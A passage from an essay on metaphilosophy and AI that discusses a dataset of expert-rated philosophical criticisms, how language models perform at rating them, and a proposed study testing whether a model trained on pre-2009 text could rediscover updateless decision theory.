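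This plan doesn't require anyone to solve metaphilosophy soon. It protects a process that seems to work but that nobody understands, an option the 2019 essay also included. The philosopher Toby Ord largely agreed with Dai, but wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement. The idea of a single capacity faces the same difficulty, because nobody can tell whether studying the capacity has improved it without some way to say how good a person is at philosophy.

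### Treating particular problems as data

Using particular problems and arguments as data about how people reason well is a middle course between working on single problems and studying philosophy in the abstract. The largest effort of this kind so far deals only with evaluating arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 criticisms of 442 short position statements. Experts rated each criticism on qualities such as its strength, its clarity and how central its target was.

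As in the LMCA part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, the ratings concern arguments, not conclusions. For example, if someone defends utilitarianism only for a finite world, nearly everyone can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant.

One of their examples is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise makes no moral claim because it only reports what she believes. A strong criticism is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the weak criticism overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the strong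 one 0.95, 1 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of the weak criticism at 0.9.

Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models generally did better at this, but that letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help. They also warned that a model might score well by recognising the style of a criticism, because the long criticisms they had written themselves were nearly always strong, while those written by models were more often weak. Even a model that rates arguments perfectly may never think of a new one.

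The three problems could also supply data about proposing. A reader of Dai's 2023 essay suggested looking for cases where someone became much less confused and turned a question that nobody could test into a technical one. The repair of UDT1, the criterion behind logical induction and Briggs's results about sure losses all seem to qualify.

In all three cases, someone stated exactly what a theory ought to do and then checked a precise rule against that requirement. This matches Zhu's view that philosophers fit definitions to intuitions. It doesn't explain where the intuitions come from, which was Dai's question. People's intuitions can also differ sharply, as they do over whether to pay in counterfactual mugging.

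Researchers could run a more demanding study by training a language model only on text from before 2009, giving it the clone puzzle, Newcomb's problem and the absent-minded driver, and checking whether it proposes choosing a policy by the prior. They could then try different instructions, such as "look for the smallest case in which your rule fails", and count how often each leads the model to that idea. Dai had published most of the idea in messages by 2001, so they would have to remove those messages from the training text. Training a model from scratch would be expensive, but the study would apply Yudkowsky's test directly, since researchers would judge each account of philosophical reasoning by whether it helped to solve a particular problem.

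Decision theory, anthropics and logical uncertainty are unusual parts of philosophy, however, because their puzzles come with payoffs and probabilities, and people can prove theorems about them. Dai noticed in 2010 that mistakes in decision theory look like objective mistakes, while answers in ethics seem to depend much more on the details of human minds. An instruction that helps a model rediscover UDT might therefore be useless for deciding how much insect suffering matters. To find out, researchers would also have to study problems from ethics and the philosophy of mind, where they have far fewer agreed successes to use as data.
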